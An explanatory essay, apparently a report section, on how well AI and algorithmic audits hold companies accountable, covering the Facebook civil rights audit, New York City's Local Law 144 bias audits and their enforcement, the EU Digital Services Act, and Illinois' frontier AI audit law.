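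However, Facebook was under pressure. Members of Congress had wanted the audit, and Facebook introduced some of the new voting policies in June 2020, during an uproar over the Trump posts. The company was also more willing to hire, train and consult than to accept rules that could stop a product from launching. A voluntary audit seems most useful to a firm that already wants to improve and needs to know how. It is much less reliable when the remedy is expensive or limits what executives may decide, which is when the public most needs assurance.

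### Goodman's later answer

Goodman returned to the problem as principal author of a March 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration. The agency had asked the public how to make AI companies accountable and received more than 1,400 comments. One of its questions was whether accountability practices could have a meaningful effect without legal standards and enforceable limits on risk. Hartzog, Richards and colleagues later answered no in *Against AI Half Measures*, because in their view companies' reason to behave accountably comes from those standards and limits.

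Goodman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, gave audits a larger role but did not expect them to work alone. The report sets out a chain with three links:

1. Developers document their systems, disclose information about them and give evaluators access.
2. Independent evaluators use this information to audit the systems or to test them by simulating attacks and misuse.
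3. Courts, regulators and customers act on the results through liability, regulation and market pressure.

The Facebook audit was weak at both ends of this chain, because the auditors lacked full details of the company's bias testing and the only immediate consequence of their findings was bad publicity. Market pressure can also serve as the consequence in this chain, and it appeared to influence Facebook in June 2020. But the chain does not specify how severe a consequence must be before it outweighs what a firm gains by ignoring an audit.

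The sixth of the eight recommendations in Goodman's report was that federal agencies require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk AI systems "as needed". Systems likely to harm people's rights or safety should "in some circumstances" face mandatory evaluation or certification, in some cases both before release and continually afterwards. Other recommendations called for guidelines for auditors, work on how liability rules apply to AI, and stronger federal capacity, which could include a national registry of audits. The report went further than Goodman and Tréhu had in 2022, when they mainly set out what lawmakers needed to specify, but its qualified wording left agencies much discretion.

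The recommendation could take legal effect only if agencies used their existing powers or Congress granted new ones. Goodman also expected some of the necessary standards to come from work under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, and three days later told officials to review what agencies had done under it. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and asked it to arrange voluntary testing agreements with developers. By the end of that year, the federal government had not adopted a general requirement for independent evaluation of high-risk AI systems.

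## Mandates: what laws requiring audits have achieved

Some city, state and European laws require AI audits, but the United States has no general federal requirement. A firm covered by one of these laws can no longer avoid an audit just because it fears the result. Whether the law also prevents audit-washing depends on how much it lets the firm decide. Researchers have the most evidence on New York City's Local Law 144.

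### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers and employment agencies to screen candidates with an "automated employment decision tool" unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The city council passed the law in November 2021. Enforcement began in July 2023, after the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote detailed rules.

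The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which collects the law, rules and official guidance, answers some of Goodman and Tréhu's four questions precisely. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the city does not approve auditors, and the employer or vendor can choose any auditor who meets these conditions.

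The rules also specify the method. If a tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool scores candidates, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can be a poor guide to who gets hired. An employer that interviews only the top-scoring tenth of applicants could reject nearly all the women even if men and women were equally likely to score above the median.

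Local Law 144 lacks an audit standard. No impact ratio counts as a failure, and according to the city's guidance, the law "does not require any specific actions" after a bad result. In one of the rules' sample audits, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. The sample includes only 12 Asian women, but the law would let an employer publish such a result and keep using the tool. The auditor would not have to check whether culture-fit scores predict job performance. Other discrimination laws still apply, and the department refers discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

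Employers also have wide discretion over whether the law covers them. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software while only one needs an audit. The law does not cover software that searches for potential applicants and invites them to apply.

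### What an impact ratio can hide

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a tool selects 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. This just meets the four-fifths rule, the US rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

Suppose another 20 applicants did not state their sex. The auditor must report how many there were but leave them out of the calculation, and the city does not allow auditors to use software to infer sex or race. The published ratio remains 0.8, whatever happened to these applicants.

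| The 20 unrecorded applicants | Men's selection rate | Women's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 50/100 = 0.50 | 40/100 = 0.40 | 0.80 |
| All women, all rejected | 50/100 = 0.50 | 40/120 = 0.33 | 0.67 |
| All women, all selected | 50/100 = 0.50 | 60/120 = 0.50 | 1.00 |
| All men, all rejected | 50/120 = 0.42 | 40/100 = 0.40 | 0.96 |

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) used this reasoning to test published bias audits. If the tool selected *s* of a group's *n* recorded applicants, and another *x* applicants are unrecorded, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). Dividing both figures by the selection rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio. The method holds the other groups' rates fixed and allows every unrecorded applicant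 to belong to a single group. That is unlikely, so the range shows the extremes rather than an estimate of the true ratio.

### Few employers published anything

Five months after enforcement began, *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reported on a search of 391 employers' websites by 155 student investigators acting as job seekers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5 per cent) and notices to candidates from 13 (3 per cent). Gerchick and colleagues later wrote that the study had found 13 unique audit reports. The two counts of audit reports could both be right if some employers posted the same report, which is plausible because the rules allow employers that use the same tool to share an audit.

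The students found no audit for 95 per cent of the employers, but the study cannot show how many of these employers broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool was not covered. It might also have an audit that it was unlawfully keeping private, or one that the students failed to find. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one.

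Employers that expected a bad audit result also had a financial reason to decide that the law didn't cover their tools and publish nothing. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation, and each day of use is a separate violation, so the researchers put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A discrimination case can cost far more, and a published audit with a low impact ratio could help someone bring one. No federal body had promised employers any protection in return for publishing.

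This may explain why the audits in the study had such good results. Of their 386 impact ratios, 96 per cent were above 0.8. The tools may have treated groups similarly, or employers with worse results may not have published them. The law gives researchers no way to tell these explanations apart. Goodman and Tréhu worried that firms would choose undemanding audits, but Local Law 144 sometimes lets a firm choose not to be audited.

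The law is also supposed to help job seekers avoid employers with biased tools. But few employers in the study posted notices, and the rules do not require employers to offer another selection process, so a candidate who objects to the tool may have to apply elsewhere.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, searched for longer and found more. Over 18 months they collected 44 reports containing 116 separate audits, which they believe were all those available by early November 2024. The reports came from 31 organisations and covered only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report found that more than 98 per cent of Fortune 500 companies used software to track applicants, but not all such software falls under the law, so this gap does not measure non-compliance either.

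Of the 116 audits, 53 per cent contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier figure of 96 per cent above 0.8, because each audit reports many ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53 per cent. All the low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex. The results count against the strongest version of the audit-washing charge, since many employers published figures that reflected badly on their tools.

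The larger problem was missing data. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Under the researchers' extreme assumption, 70 per cent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that applicants with missing data had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share fell to 28 per cent. The real figure is unknown, but a reader could not safely treat a published ratio above 0.8 as evidence that the tool satisfied the four-fifths rule.

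Some audits showed almost nothing about how a tool treats real applicants. The rules allow auditors to use "test data" when an employer has too few records, and do not specify what that data must look like. Auditors used test data in 16 per cent of the reports. Some generated the applicants' scores at random, and one set of test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

Auditors using real records could combine data from several employers and different kinds of job. An employer's published audit could therefore contain little or none of its own data, and readers often could not tell how much. The researchers found apparently identical results in reports posted by different companies, including JetBlue and Pfizer. One auditor, DCI Consulting Group, produced all of these duplicates, and all but one concerned tools made by HireVue, whose earlier voluntary audit was criticised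 for its narrow scope. Sharing data is lawful and can make a sample large enough to analyse. But a candidate learns little from the combined results about a particular employer, which may set a much higher cut-off score than the others.

Auditors interpreted even the fixed formula differently. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1 if the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, yet 54 per cent of the audits contained a ratio above 1. Auditors generally disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison, for example when a group was very small.

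Several vendors and auditors nevertheless made broad claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. The researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. These cases closely fit the definition of audit-washing, but the researchers did not report how common they were.

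News coverage added to the false assurance. When the law took effect, some outlets reported that companies would have to prove their hiring software was free from racial and gender bias, which the law never required. These reports support the premise that outsiders take "audited" as a promise about the result, even when the text of the law is public.

### How the city enforced the law

In June 2025, Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). The previous mayor's administration had given it no new resources for the law, and it had not received many complaints.

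In an audit of the law's first two years, published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and found another reason for the low number of complaints. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 per cent of complaints about hiring tools made in test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt reported in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

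The department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, concerning matters such as the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence and the data they used. A company could have had more than one. The department had largely ignored its own investigation procedures and had not consulted the city's technology office about possible violations. Its review also could not catch employers that needed an audit and had none, because the 32 companies came from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers that had published audits.

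Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, whereas the Comptroller concluded that it could do so but rarely did. The department blamed its limited resources and said it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising better handling of complaints and closer technical reviews, but it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, to study why complaints were so rare, or to investigate fully all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells bias audits and stands to gain from stricter enforcement, but their account of the main findings agrees with DLA Piper's.

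Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has since become the department's commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, described algorithmic decision-making as one of Levine's early priorities and reported that the mayor had increased the department's budget, staff and technical capacity. It advised companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. More staff could find missing audits and challenge poor ones, but they could not use Local Law 144 to make an employer abandon a tool with a low impact ratio, because the law sets no minimum.

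### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives auditors more to examine and regulators more power to respond. Article 37 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the act, including assessing and reducing "systemic risks" such as threats to elections or children.

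The platform chooses its auditor, but the act bars it from choosing one that has sold it other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months. The auditor must also promise not to sell it such services for 12 months afterwards, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules address the kind of conflict that arose when Enron's auditor also worked as its consultant, though the platform still pays the auditor. The platform must also give the auditor access to relevant data and premises, which Local Law 144 does not require of software vendors.

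Goodman and Tréhu complained that auditors would only check how a platform handled the risks it had found itself, so a platform that overlooked a risk could still receive a good report for dealing with the others. The enacted law partly answers this complaint by requiring auditors to judge the risk assessment itself as well as the measures that follow from it. Detailed audit rules adopted by the European Commission in 2023 also require them to examine how the platform identified its risks and estimated their probability and severity. An auditor can therefore report that an assessment missed something. But neither the law nor the rules specify how much risk to an election or to children is acceptable, so auditors still have no external standard for their hardest judgement.

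A platform must at least respond to a critical audit. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the auditor must recommend specific improvements. The platform has one month to adopt a plan for carrying them out, or explain why it will not and what it will do instead. Facebook's civil rights auditors could not require such a response. A negative opinion does not automatically lead to a penalty, but the Commission can investigate and fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the act. For a large company, that is a far stronger incentive than New York's fines of $1,500 a day.

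The choice of auditors may weaken the system. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), Terzis, Veale and Gaumann predicted that traditional auditing firms would play a large part. They warned that these firms could reduce the work to standard routines, and that subcontracting and tight timetables could dilute more ambitious methods. They wrote before the platforms published their first audit reports in late 2024. Large accounting firms can assemble big teams quickly, and losing one client is less likely to ruin them. But experience in checking whether a company followed its procedures does not equip an auditor to judge whether a recommendation algorithm harms children.

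### Illinois and the largest AI developers

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of companies that develop the most advanced AI models. California and New York had already passed laws on these companies' safety practices. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that such laws generally rely on documents and reports the developers produce themselves. The Illinois law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, adds independent verification.

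A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and update it every year. It must cover areas such as cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the company's own use of its models, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The law also sets rules for auditors' access and for reporting, keeping and publishing audit results. Because it covers only the largest developers, a missing audit should be much easier to notice than among New York City's many employers.

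Under the Illinois law, the developer hires an auditor to examine its compliance each year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The developer chooses among independent auditors, as in New York and the EU. It also writes the framework, so if auditors check only whether it followed that framework, the developer could pass by setting itself easy goals, as Google could with its privacy assessments. To avoid this, auditors would have to judge whether the framework is adequate for the risks, which is harder because experts have not settled how much testing a dangerous capability requires.

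The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audit requirement does not begin until 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). The delay gives developers time to find auditors and agree on methods, but it also lets them release models in 2027 before undergoing any audit under the law.
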